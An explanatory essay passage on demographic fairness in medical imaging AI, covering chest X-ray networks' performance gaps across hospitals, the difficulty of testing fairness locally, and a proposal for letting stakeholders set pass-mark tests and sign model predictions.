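Two kinds of remedy worked well on new patients from Boston. One prioritizes the group on which the network performs worst, as Sagawa and colleagues did in their work on birds. The other trains a second network to predict a patient's group from the first network's features, and trains the first network to make those predictions fail. Networks trained the standard way to detect enlarged hearts had a gap of 20 points between patients over 80 and those under 40. These methods could close that gap while keeping a similar AUC.

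As the lung-fluid example would suggest, networks with smaller fairness gaps in recognising healthy X-rays tended to have larger differences between groups in *calibration*, meaning how closely a score of, say, 40% matches the share of patients with that score who have the condition. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) makes the related point that removing demographic information can create new bias.

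The improvement often didn't carry over to other sites. Yang and colleagues compared the networks' fairness gaps in Boston with those elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and patient grouping. In five of these, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Overall accuracy carried over much more reliably.

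For example, a network trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays had no significant gap between its error rates for men and women there. In Boston, it wrongly called ill women healthy 3.2 percentage points more often than ill men. The move to Boston had raised this error rate by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men.

This doesn't mean that removing demographic information is pointless. Across 42 comparisons at new sites, the method that hides a patient's group from the second network gave the smallest average gap. Choosing the networks whose features revealed least about the patient also worked better than choosing those with the smallest gap at the original site. A small gap at one hospital just isn't good evidence of a small gap at the next. (Only two of the six collections recorded race, so the evidence about race at a new site is thinner than the evidence about age and sex.)

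The choice of test patients can also create or hide a gap. Glocker and colleagues tested a network at Stanford that wrongly classified Black patients as healthy 3 percentage points more often than White patients. The difference disappeared when they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in age and disease rates. But on the matched patients, the network still detected 72% of lung-fluid cases in Black patients, compared with 78% in White patients.

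### Who should decide?

Yang and colleagues think that whoever deploys a model should decide whether it may use race as a stand-in for other causes of disease. But when a demographic attribute is itself a cause, as sex is for breast cancer, they say the model should rely on it as much as its true effect warrants.

There are good reasons to give hospitals a large say. They know who their patients are and what happens after a positive result, and they can find problems that a developer's tests miss. MIT News reports that some of the models that performed best at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. Haoran Zhang, a lead author on the study by Yang and colleagues, advised in an article from MIT that hospitals with enough data should train models on their own patients.

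Many hospitals don't have enough data even to test for a gap. Suppose a network misses about 20% of ill patients, and a hospital tests it on 50 ill women and 50 ill men. Chance would typically shift the measured gap by about 8 percentage points, so the hospital could easily overlook a real gap of 3.2 points. The hospital also can't rely on its radiologists to notice. *When algorithms infer gender* repeats a warning from Gichoya and colleagues that radiologists usually don't know a patient's race, so they couldn't tell if a model's errors fell mainly on one group.

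Developers have more data and can change the training, but they also have a product to sell. A regulator can require tests at several hospitals and monitoring after release. Yang and colleagues report that in 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test medical AI on data from outside sites, and relied on the developers' own assessments. MIT reports that the agency had approved 882 devices that use AI by May of that year, 671 of them for radiology.

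In the lung-fluid example, none of these groups has special authority to choose between missing more illness and ordering more unnecessary follow-up. Doctors can estimate how much harm each error does. Patients have the strongest claim to say which error they would rather risk, because they have to live with the errors, though they may disagree with one another.

### Letting each side write a test

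*Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that anyone with an interest in a model, such as its developers, users, activists or journalists, may collect examples that matter to them and set a pass mark in advance. The developer then runs the model on each collection and reports whether it passed. Under this scheme, a model is fair only with respect to a named set of tests, so anyone who calls it fair should expect to be asked which examples it was tested on and who collected them.

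Patients worried about the loss of accuracy that Glocker and colleagues found could collect X-rays from Black patients with confirmed lung fluid and require a network to detect the fluid in at least 80% of them. They would not need to know how the network works or whether it can identify a patient's race. A test can consist of a single example. Lopez-Paz and colleagues would reject an image-labelling system for giving one person a non-human label, even though one mistake barely changes the average error.

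Lopez-Paz and colleagues refuse to combine the test results into one score, because that would hide which group had a complaint. They suggest keeping some tests private so that developers can't train a model to pass them. Tests may also expire as social norms change.

The scheme is only a proposal, and parts of it look hard to carry out. Outsiders often can't query a model, such as one a bank uses to decide on loans, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues accept that giving them access would require legislation. The scheme also allows only real examples, to stop people from submitting trick questions. But Dixon and colleagues used artificial sentences to measure the bias of their toxicity filter, so this rule would exclude a test that helped reveal a real problem.

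Two reasonable tests can also conflict. A doctor might require scores that are equally well calibrated for Black and White patients, while a patients' group requires the network to miss the same share of ill patients in each group. When the rates of disease differ, an imperfect network generally can't pass both tests. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect incompatible tests and say that people should discuss a failure, which might lead to a better model, a narrower use for it, or a decision not to use machine learning. Their scheme would make the conflict visible and give patients evidence to argue with, but somebody would still have to decide which failures are acceptable and who may submit tests.

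### Before training or afterwards?

Setting pass marks in advance makes it harder for developers to choose a flattering test. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing any one fairness test by luck, and the tests are independent. A developer who runs ten tests and reports only the best result has a 65% chance of reporting a pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Setting standards early also lets the people affected have a say while the developer can still easily change the training.

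A developer could also change the model after a complaint and deny that the old version made the error. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest digital signatures to prevent this. The developer computes a *hash* of the model, a short code that changes if anything in the model changes, and uses it to create a private key and a public key. The developer signs each prediction with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Since a dishonest developer could still sign a new model's predictions with the old model's key, independent experts would have to check the process under a confidentiality agreement.

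One reason to judge correlations after a model has learned them is that nobody can list everything it might learn. Before Gichoya and colleagues published their results, few radiologists would have asked for a test of whether a network could predict a patient's race. Nobody could have listed the knee feature as permitted in advance either.

This is a good argument against fixing the permitted features before training, but a weaker one against fixing the required results. A hospital can decide beforehand that a network must detect at least 80% of lung-fluid cases in every racial group. The rule would cover harm from an unforeseen racial shortcut while still letting the network find something new in the image. For medical models, where a missed illness can't be undone, this seems better than waiting for complaints.

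Some defects will still be surprises. OpenAI could hardly have set a limit on how often a model mentions goblins before it had noticed the problem. When an unexpected defect appears, developers can add a test for the next model, explain why they added it, and keep the old model's results on record under the standard it was built to meet.
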